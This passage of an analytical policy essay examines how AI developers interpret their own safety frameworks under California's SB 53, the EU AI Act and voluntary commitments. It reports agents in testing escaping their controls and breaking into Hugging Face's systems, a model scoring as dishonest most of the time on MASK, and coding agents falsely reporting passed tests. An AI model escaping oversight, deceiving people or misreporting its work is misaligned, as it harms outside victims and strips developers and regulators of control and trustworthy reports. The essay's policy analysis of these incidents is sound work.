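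OpenAI's reading applies the condition in one column to the other. This reading has some support in the framework, under which staff should select safeguards by working out how the associated risk could arise in a particular deployment. If the harm can occur only when a model acts alone for a long time, a model that cannot do so does not need protection against it. The safeguards column is also headed "guidelines", which suggests some flexibility.

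The literal reading is still stronger, because when OpenAI wanted to limit a safeguard, it wrote the limit next to it, as with the words "for large-scale internal deployment". It could have added "if the model has long-range autonomy" in the same place.

OpenAI's reading also makes the cybersecurity rule largely redundant. The framework's separate entry for long-range autonomy already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any autonomous model rated High or Critical in any category, including cybersecurity. The cybersecurity rule would then add little beyond specifying the standard for large-scale internal use.

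The framework also already allows for the argument that OpenAI made. It lists several claims a company could use to show that it has dealt with misalignment, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. On the literal reading, OpenAI could have used GPT-5.3-Codex internally without building any new protection. But it would have had to claim in a safeguards report that the model could not carry out tasks autonomously, say how well its tests supported this, and estimate the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group would then have judged whether this was sufficient.

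Under OpenAI's reading, the same belief about autonomy means the company does not need to write the report at all. The two readings therefore differ more in how much evidence OpenAI must produce before using a model than in which models it may use.

### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Under OpenAI's reading, the company complied only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding.

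OpenAI named only one proxy, TerminalBench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks through a computer's command line. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 per cent on version 2.0, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex and 65.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI admitted that it had neither robust evaluations nor thresholds for long-range autonomy. Without a threshold, a TerminalBench score could not show whether the model was autonomous.

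Other results in the system card are mixed. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to tell it to continue.

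The framework sets a fairly high standard for long-range autonomy, requiring that a model be able to carry out something like a major cyberattack without human direction. A model that stops to ask for hints may well not meet that standard, so OpenAI could have been right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

However, OpenAI treated uncertainty about hacking and autonomy differently. It assumed that the model was High for cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked autonomy because its tests had not shown otherwise. Mowshowitz praised the first decision and argued that OpenAI should have applied the same principle to autonomy. OpenAI could reply that long-range autonomy is only a research category, for which the framework sets no High level. But on OpenAI's own reading, autonomy determines whether a required safeguard applies, so the company needed a reliable way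 to measure it.

### The allegation under SB 53

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore violated SB 53. It argued that the company could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous tasks. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me", as Nolan reported. Adler and Mowshowitz also rejected OpenAI's interpretation.

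OpenAI denied any violation. Its spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the company's full testing and governance process.

To win a case, the Attorney General would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework in February 2026, which it very probably was. He would then have to persuade a court either that the safeguard was required whether or not the model was autonomous, or that the model was autonomous. The first argument, which follows the literal reading, is easier because it avoids a technical dispute that OpenAI's own tests could not settle. The company's admission about its monitoring would help show that the safeguard was missing.

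OpenAI's best defence would be that the rule is unclear, since courts are often reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule. That reluctance makes less sense when the company wrote the rule, because excusing it would reward vague drafting. In contract cases, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state here.

The note in the system card does not solve OpenAI's legal problem. If it only clarified the rule, the obligation did not change, and a court would still have to decide what the original text meant. If it changed the rule, SB 53 would allow the change with a published justification, but this would not excuse large-scale internal use that had already happened under the old text. In either case, SB 53 would not cover internal use before January 2026.

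Mowshowitz thought the dispute showed both the strength and the weakness of SB 53. The law let people hold OpenAI to its framework, but it also exposed the company to a penalty for making a good commitment and then being honest about not having met it. He also said he would not have delayed the release by even one day to avoid the likely fine.

The question became more important in March 2026, when the reading began to matter for a model with far more uses than coding. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model for which the company had implemented protections for High cyber capability.

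### What California has done since

When the allegation became public in February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The California Attorney General's Office has instead pursued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. It opened an investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (2026), and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), also said it was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law.

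California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance law. It does not cite SB 53, although the unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

The lawsuit nevertheless concerns a similar gap between promises and conduct. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes a further accusation that the company obstructed the investigation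 by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. No court has ruled on these claims.

In the Hugging Face attack, models inside OpenAI escaped their controls, which is the kind of danger the disputed rule was meant to address. This makes the rule look sensible in hindsight, but it does not show that following the literal reading in February would have prevented the attack, which involved experimental models five months later.

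### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's rule was much clearer than OpenAI's because it contained a number. Under the framework that the company published in August 2025, it would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK.

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI designed MASK to distinguish lies from mistakes. They first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it treats as true. Then they pressure it to say something else, for instance by asking it to act as the spokesperson for a company hiding a scandal. If the model contradicts its earlier answer, the new answer counts as a lie. If it gives the same false answer both times, such as that a product is safe, it counts as mistaken but not dishonest.

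One week after publishing its limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent, according to Gallagher. xAI's model card shows that this figure is a dishonesty rate. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding.

This argument has some merit, because a programmer who asks a model to repair a database does not usually ask it to cover up a scandal, so MASK may be a poor guide to how the model behaves at work. But Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that takes actions than with one that only talks. A coding agent can also lie in ways that matter, such as reporting that a program passed its tests when it did not. If xAI thought MASK was the wrong test for coding models, it could have written an exception and chosen another test. It had finished the framework only a week earlier, when it presumably knew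 a coding model was coming.

Unlike the earlier model, the later Grok 4.1 Thinking stayed within the limit. Gallagher calls its score of 49 per cent an "honesty rate", which appears to be a mistake. xAI's model card calls it a dishonesty rate, and only that reading fits her description of the score as just below the threshold.

The result was so close to the limit that the model might have passed by chance. The public version of MASK has 1,000 questions. If xAI asked each one once, the standard error of a score of 49 per cent would be about √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is about twice that, so the model's true rate could plausibly be between 46 and 52 per cent. xAI followed the rule as written, but a more cautious company would set its limit to allow for this error, or repeat the test.

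No American law required xAI to follow its framework when it released either model in 2025. The European Commission could not yet enforce the EU AI Act's rules, and xAI's promises at the Seoul summit were voluntary.

On 1 January 2026, the same limit became part of xAI's legal framework. If xAI had released a model that spring with a score of 71.9 per cent, and had trained it with enough computing power for SB 53 to apply, the Attorney General would have had a simpler case than the one against OpenAI, because he could have compared the score with the limit. xAI removed the limit in June, so that comparison was no longer possible.

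### Google's Deep Think update

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend more computing power on a problem before answering. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to test abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as Gallagher quotes it. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any new evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found no reason in them to hold back the release.

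Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had probably already been running on this new model. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google referred people to the evaluation of the previous model. The timing makes Gallagher's inference plausible but does not prove it, because Google could have developed the two products in parallel. Mowshowitz called it "rather unacceptable" that Google had released the Deep Think update without any discussion of safety.

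The comparison between 84.6 and 31.1 per cent overstates the update's effect, because the lower score is for Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think. The fairer comparison is with the previous version of Deep Think, for which Google reported 45.1 per cent in November 2025. Even by that comparison, the score nearly doubled. Solving visual puzzles is not dangerous in itself, but the framework refers to an increase in performance, and it is hard to call this one immaterial.

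Whether the underlying model was new also matters little under that wording. If Google had left Gemini 3 Pro unchanged and given it 50 times as long to think, an attacker using the product would still have had a more capable assistant than the one Google originally tested. Google's first answer would be adequate only if the earlier evaluations had covered the model with a similar amount of thinking time.

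Google's second answer is a better defence. The rule Gallagher quoted requires Google to carry out evaluations, and Google said it had done so. The remaining dispute is about publication. Unless the evaluations were published, outsiders could not judge whether they were adequate.

SB 53, which was in force by then, requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the update ran on a new model, Google should have published a report by 12 February, and the model card it published a week later was late. If the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, Google had to publish a report only if extra thinking time and related changes count as a substantial modification, which the statute does not define. California does not appear to have taken any public action over the release.

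### "Experimental" models and models not at the frontier

Two disputes in spring 2025 were about what a company calls a release. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies had voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and safety testing of significant new models.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card and soon made it available for free in the Gemini app. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental. She said that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it planned to gather feedback first and publish a model card when it made the model generally available.

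This approach is reasonable when a few hundred testers try an unfinished product. It is much less reasonable when anyone can use the model, because an attacker gets the same help from it whatever Google calls the release. Google published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

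OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". Adler told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing, but acknowledged that they were voluntary.

OpenAI had a fair argument about risk. It already had stronger reasoning models, and it released one of them, o3, with a system card two days later. If the strongest model is safe enough, a weaker one usually adds little danger, and staff can spend their time testing the models that matter most.

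Whether GPT-4.1 was at the frontier depended on what OpenAI compared it with. The 2023 White House commitments applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, and GPT-4 was among the examples. GPT-4.1 was clearly more capable than GPT-4, so the commitments would cover it if the benchmark stayed fixed at that frontier. If the benchmark moves with each new release, a company can avoid reporting on a capable model when it has already released a better one.

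The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published the day after releasing GPT-4.1 leaves similar discretion. It covers every "frontier model" that the company plans to release but does not define the term. OpenAI also promises to publish information about "major deployments". If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

No law in force in March or April 2025 required either company to publish a safety report. SB 53 has since removed some of the companies' discretion by defining the models it covers by training compute, so a company can no longer avoid the reporting duty by declaring that a model is not at the frontier. Outsiders may still be unable to check which models are covered, because companies often keep their training compute secret.

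Labeling a model "experimental" could still have some legal effect. Under SB 53, a company does not "deploy" a model if it gives outsiders access primarily to develop or evaluate it. Google could use this exception for a limited trial with selected testers, but would have difficulty using it for a model offered free to the general public, even if it hoped to learn from users' feedback.

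## Models, incidents and countries outside a law's reach

SB 53's compute threshold limits companies' discretion over which models the law covers, but many advanced models now need less compute than the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations.

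A rule may also not apply to what a company does internally before releasing a model, or to models the company does not offer in the country that made the rule. These gaps can reduce the regulation a company faces, whether or not it meant to use them.

### Estimating training compute

Researchers commonly estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

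Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more per parameter to work out how to correct it.

Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, operations. This is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but just below the threshold of 10^26 in California's SB 53. If later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which also count under SB 53, used more than about 4 per cent as much compute as the original run, the model would become a frontier model under that law.

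Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, falls between the two thresholds. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. Many recent models have specialised parts and use only a few of them at a time. If the hypothetical model used only 100 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training would take 2.4 × 10^25 operations, well below California's threshold.

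Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on what the developer counts. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, whereas SB 53's definition does not mention it. This matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability while its own training stays below the threshold.

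New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models. Legislators removed that provision in March 2026 when they adopted California's wording, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article by Maldonado for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

### Duties attached to models and to developers

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, citing a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" could still be true if the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations.

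Even one such model would matter legally, because some of SB 53's duties apply to a developer once it has begun training a single model above the threshold. Other duties apply to each model separately.

| Duty under SB 53 | What triggers it | Effect on a smaller model from the same large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Having begun to train any model above the line, and revenue above $500 million | The developer still needs a framework, but it need not cover the smaller model |
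| Publish a transparency report | Releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | No report required |
| Report critical safety incidents | An incident involving a frontier model | No report required |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Internal use of a frontier model | The summaries need not cover the smaller model |
| Avoid misleading statements | Statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk | General statements about risk management are still covered |

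Anthropic has published a compliance framework for SB 53, so it evidently regards itself as a covered developer. But if it released a Claude model below the law's compute threshold without a system card, California's Attorney General probably could not sue over the missing report. He might still have a case if Anthropic had promised in its framework to assess smaller models too.

Anthropic publishes system cards for its major models anyway, so the gap has probably made little difference to what the public learns about them. It could matter more for a developer that trained all its models with 6 × 10^25 operations. That company would not be a frontier developer under SB 53, however large its revenue or dangerous its models, so it would not need a framework or have to report any incident.

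### Whether Anthropic chose to stay below the line

The innocent explanation is that companies have learned to train better models with less compute. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an older estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

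At either rate, a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. Suppose a certain level of ability required 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced that threshold. Three years later, the same ability would require about 6 × 10^24 operations at the slower rate (10^26 ÷ 2^4) and about 5 × 10^23 at the faster one (10^26 ÷ 6^3). Both are below even the EU's threshold.

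Anthropic would want these savings even without SB 53, because training is expensive and the same chips can serve paying customers. In a passage that backslashN quotes, Anthropic stated that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. If it had been trimming its training runs to avoid the law, its models would probably cluster just under that number.

Anthropic has also proposed a legal threshold of 10^25 operations, which would probably bring back many of the models that California's threshold leaves out. That would be an odd proposal from a company that wanted those models to stay outside the law. A proposal commits the company to little until someone adopts it, but Anthropic also volunteered the figures that show why the current threshold works badly.

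Anthropic could have disclosed its training compute figures earlier. Outsiders had been using estimates that Kaplan described as typically too high. Nesov, for example, had guessed that the original training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois adopted California's threshold in 2026 without knowing that it would not cover most of that year's Claude models, and they might have chosen a lower one if they had known. But companies usually keep training compute secret because rivals could learn something about their methods from it, so Anthropic's failure to disclose the figures is not good evidence that it tried to mislead legislators.

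A different company could still deliberately stay under the threshold. If it planned a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations, it could cut the training data by 5 per cent and lose very little performance. A regulator that saw only the final number of operations could not easily tell whether the company had made the cut to avoid the law or to save money.

### Better ways to decide which models to cover

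Before the disclosure, researchers worried more that fixed thresholds would catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, warned that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time. Raising the threshold now would leave out even more of the efficient models.

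A fixed threshold for training compute can cover an inefficient model that poses little danger and miss a more efficient one that poses more. Maldonado argues that the present definitions have "no strong technical basis" and proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. She also points out that reasoning models use much of their compute when answering questions, which training thresholds don't count. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that such laws could lose effectiveness once companies found ways to improve models without larger pretraining runs.

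Nobody can know what a model can do without testing it, and no agency can test every model. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an inspector can check it afterwards. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using it to pick out models for closer examination. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advises regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

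The EU already has most of the tools it needs to adjust which models its law covers. A company can try to show that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is less capable than the most advanced ones, the AI Office can designate dangerous models below that threshold, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, the department that reviews the definitions can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass them.

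Another option is to cover companies rather than models. A proposed California ballot measure, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January, would create a commission to oversee companies that do substantial AI research in the state and exceed a certain size. A company can make one model cheaper to train, but it would struggle to shrink its whole research programme to escape the law. A size test would still miss a small company with a dangerous model.

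### Incidents before release

SB 53 is also weak on incidents that happen before a model is released. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident, although Politico reported that it fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

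Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires either physical injury or catastrophic harm. An unreleased model could break into a payroll company and copy the records of two million people without causing either.

The remaining possibility is SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers. It requires a material increase in catastrophic risk but no injury, and it exempts tests designed to provoke deception. The state could plausibly argue that the exemption does not cover a test of hacking ability. The developer could plausibly reply that the model had evaded a technical barrier without deceiving anyone, or that it had not materially increased catastrophic risk.

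A high bar for reporting makes some sense. Developers run dangerous tests to find problems before the public can use a model, and some might test less aggressively if they had to report every failure to the state. The state could also receive so many minor reports that it missed a serious one. But these are weak reasons to exempt an intrusion into another company's systems, because the harm has already spread beyond the laboratory.

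The confidential risk summaries that large developers send to the state fill only part of this gap, because they assess possible events rather than report actual ones. The California Legislature, in its summary of the bill, also describes them as covering risk from "internal use", and it is unclear whether that includes testing an unfinished model.

The public learns even less, because a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. If a company decides a model is too dangerous to release but keeps using it for research, it may never have to publish one.

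This gives companies a reason to keep models internal, but nothing suggests that OpenAI kept its models internal in July for legal reasons. It was testing them, as its safety framework required before release. Legislators, not OpenAI, wrote the definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI disclosed what had happened, and in August asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation.

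However, the other party was an independent company that could have made the intrusion public itself, so disclosure was not entirely voluntary. More encouragingly, The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. But an incident that stayed within a company's own network would have no outside victim to report it. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

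### Investigating an internal incident

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that even when a company must report an incident, the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. If a company reports that a model disabled its monitoring, but the company has already deleted the records of what the model did next, the state might not be able to establish how serious the incident was.

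General laws, such as those on consumer protection, can help fill these gaps. In an August letter to OpenAI, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states asked the company to preserve its records and warned that it could face court sanctions if it did not. They also demanded that it stop one type of internal hacking test until it showed that it could run such tests responsibly. California's lawsuit in November also relied on general laws.

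So other laws may still cover an incident that falls outside SB 53. But those laws apply mainly after the damage is done, and they depend on an attorney general finding out about it. They do not give the state an early warning from the company.

California may close the gap in 2027. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations that Newsom released in November, on which a group of experts advised the state. Under these, the state would require independent testing during training and development as well as at release, widen incident reporting, require proven plans for containing dangerous models, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It would also set baseline standards for all AI companies. The compute threshold would then matter less, but Maldonado's worry about burdening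 developers whose models pose no exceptional risk would apply again.

These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Singer and colleagues also say California still needs better reporting of serious incidents to the government.

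### Refusals to sign the EU Code of Practice

Two companies openly declined some of the commitments offered in Europe. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to delay parts of the Act.

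xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, but that the rest of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. The chapter it signed contains the code's heaviest duties, which apply only to the most advanced models. The chapters it rejected deal with technical documentation and copyright. Its partial signature is therefore poor evidence that xAI wanted to avoid safety rules in particular, and better evidence that it wanted more freedom over its training data.

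The AI Act still applies to Meta and xAI despite these decisions, because it covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Without the code, Meta must show by other means that it meets all of its duties, and xAI must do the same for its duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission has warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, which would be almost $5 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164 billion. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

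Refusing to sign the code does have a legal advantage. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but in fairly general terms. The code turns this into specific commitments, such as deadlines for reporting incidents and a role for outside evaluators. A company that has not signed can argue that a less demanding method also satisfies the Act. The advantage may be small, because the Commission could still judge that method against the code.

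Critics of Meta could point to the companies that did sign, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Google signed even though it had publicly expressed some of Meta's worries about the effect on European innovation. Because these companies signed, it is hard to argue that compliance is impossible, though a company could still argue that it is unnecessary or too expensive.

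Among the shifts that critics describe as avoiding regulation, Meta's refusal to sign the code has one of the clearest stated motives, because the company said it objected to the rules themselves. But Meta was refusing voluntary commitments that it considered broader than the law, and did not claim the law didn't apply to it. As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have signed the code, and xAI does not appear to have signed the other two chapters.

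### Withholding models from the EU

A company can avoid more of the EU's rules by not offering a model there. Meta partly did this with Llama 3.2 in September 2024. Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download and adapt most Llama models. But for the Llama 3.2 models that could process images, the terms did not give these rights to people living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. Meta applied the same restriction to Llama 4 in April 2025.

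Meta had said in July 2024 that it would hold back these models because of the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment. The main dispute at the time was over data protection. At the Irish data protection authority's request, Meta had just paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts, and it wanted regulators to say clearly what the law allowed.

The choice of models supports this explanation. Llama 3.1 405B, which exceeds the EU's compute threshold for the most advanced models, remained available to Europeans. The larger of the two restricted Llama 3.2 models had 90 billion parameters and was probably below the threshold. Withholding the Llama 3.2 models therefore probably did not help Meta avoid the AI Act's rules for models above the threshold. Those rules were also almost a year from taking effect.

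The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argued that a licence that excludes Europeans is not open source, although Meta promoted Llama as such. The restriction could also serve as a lobbying tactic, because European businesses that lose access to a model have a reason to press for weaker rules. At the time, Meta was publicly campaigning for clearer and more consistent decisions by European regulators. Meta may have had both legal and lobbying motives, since a company with a genuine legal worry would also want the law to change.

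Meta's Llama 3.2 licence mainly restricted European developers and did little to protect the European public from any danger in the models. Meta let Europeans use products that other companies had built with the models, so a resident of Berlin could use an American app containing Llama 3.2 that a company in Berlin was not allowed to build.

This exception may also have weakened the legal protection the restriction gave Meta. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes a model from the EU market can pass a provider's duties to another company that brings the model in. The exclusion must cover the model's use in products for that market, but Meta's terms permitted some of that use.

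Other companies besides Meta have also treated Europe differently. Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues (2026) write in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* that frontier AI companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. For most of that time, the UK had no law comparable to the AI Act, so the Act cannot explain all the delays. Data protection law, which is similar in both places, is a more likely common cause, and some companies may have launched first in their largest market.

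A company that withholds a model from the EU escapes duties there, but it also gives up the revenue, and Europeans avoid some of the risk. Releasing a model under a narrow reading of a safety rule is different, because the company keeps its customers and the public bears the risk. Withdrawal is less fair when the danger can cross borders. Someone could use a model in the United States to develop a pathogen or a cyberattack that harms people in Europe, and European regulators would have had no say in the safeguards.

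## Voluntary safeguards announced while rules are being considered

A company can also adopt a safeguard of its own while legislators are considering a stricter rule. The people who wanted the rule may then decide that its additional benefit is not worth a long campaign. Economists explained how this works for pollution more than 20 years before it became an issue in AI.

### How a milder measure can prevent a law

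In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) built a model in which the public has to spend money and effort to get a law passed. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and the public then decides whether to campaign for a law that requires more. Companies can prevent the campaign while cutting less than the law would require, as long as they cut enough that the law's extra benefit isn't worth the money and effort of passing it.

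Suppose, using invented figures, that a law would be worth 80 to the public and that a successful campaign would cost 50. The public would gain 80 − 50 = 30, so it campaigns. Now suppose that the company first introduces a voluntary measure worth 35. The law would add only 80 − 35 = 45, which is less than the 50 it costs to get, so nobody campaigns. If L is the value of the law, V the value of the voluntary measure and C the cost of the campaign, a campaign is worthwhile only if

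L − V > C

The company therefore needs a V of at least L − C, which is 30 here.

The company benefits if the measure costs it less than the law would. If the law would have cost it 60 and the measure costs 20, it saves 40. The public also benefits, ending up with 35 instead of 30. The main defence of such measures is that, whatever the figures, even a company that cares only about avoiding regulation has to leave the public at least as well off as a campaign would, because otherwise the measure would not prevent the campaign.

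Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the model on data about releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced their releases when the threat increased. This is evidence that companies respond to the threat, but it doesn't show that their response prevented any law.

Lyon gave a real example in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in a magazine published by the Cato Institute, a think tank. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry created Responsible Care, a programme of voluntary safety rules that every member of its trade association had to accept. One of the programme's main aims was to prevent excessive government intervention.

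Voluntary action can also make a law more likely. In the same article, Lyon describes DuPont's 1988 promise to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments took this as a sign that a phase-out was affordable and tightened the international rules two years later. DuPont profited because it led the market in substitutes. Companies' safety frameworks similarly helped lead to SB 53.

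### A promise that the company can withdraw

The defence assumes that the voluntary measure lasts, or that the public can respond if it doesn't. Lyon relies on the second assumption, arguing that activists can later use the political resources they saved. In the example, if the company dropped its measure and a campaign still cost 50, the public could campaign and gain 30. The company would know this and have a reason to keep its promise.

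The argument fails if campaigning has become more expensive in the meantime. Public attention may have moved on after a scandal, sympathetic legislators may have left office, or the company may have much more money for lobbying. If the cost of a campaign rises from 50 to 90, campaigning for a law worth 80 no longer makes sense. The company can then withdraw the measure and leave the public with nothing, whereas the earlier campaign would have produced a net gain of 30.

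A public that foresaw this would consider how likely the company was to keep the measure. Campaigning now brings 30, while waiting brings 35 if the company keeps the measure and nothing if the company withdraws it. Waiting is therefore better only if the company is more than about 86 per cent (30/35) likely to keep it. Few voluntary AI policies have been stable enough to justify that much confidence. Anthropic, for example, removed its pause commitment.

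Another assumption of the model is that people know what a measure is worth. If a safeguard appears to be worth 35 but is worth only 10, the public may give up its campaign and lose 20. AI safeguards are particularly hard for outsiders to value because companies run most of the tests themselves.

According to Lyon's Cato Institute article, industries tend to regulate themselves when they face a strong threat of regulation, whereas American governments tend to sponsor voluntary programmes when there is no such threat, because political resistance has already ruled out anything stronger. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, writes that these programmes may be "weak tools". They can also make matters worse, because an industry that expects a comfortable voluntary programme to follow the defeat of a bill has more reason to fight the bill and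 less reason to regulate itself.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included having people inside and outside the companies try to make their models misbehave, protecting unreleased model weights, developing ways to mark AI-generated images and audio, and publishing safety reports of the kind later at issue in the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1.

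The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes the companies' promises as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", not as a substitute for law. It also says that the companies intend the promises to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. That intention does not oblige them to continue, so a company could still withdraw before such regulations exist.

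No government can enforce the commitments themselves, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) points out that the commitments include no mechanism for checking or enforcing compliance. The law firm adds that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still take action for deception against a company that broke its public promises, which would involve the same difficulties as a case over a voluntary safety framework.

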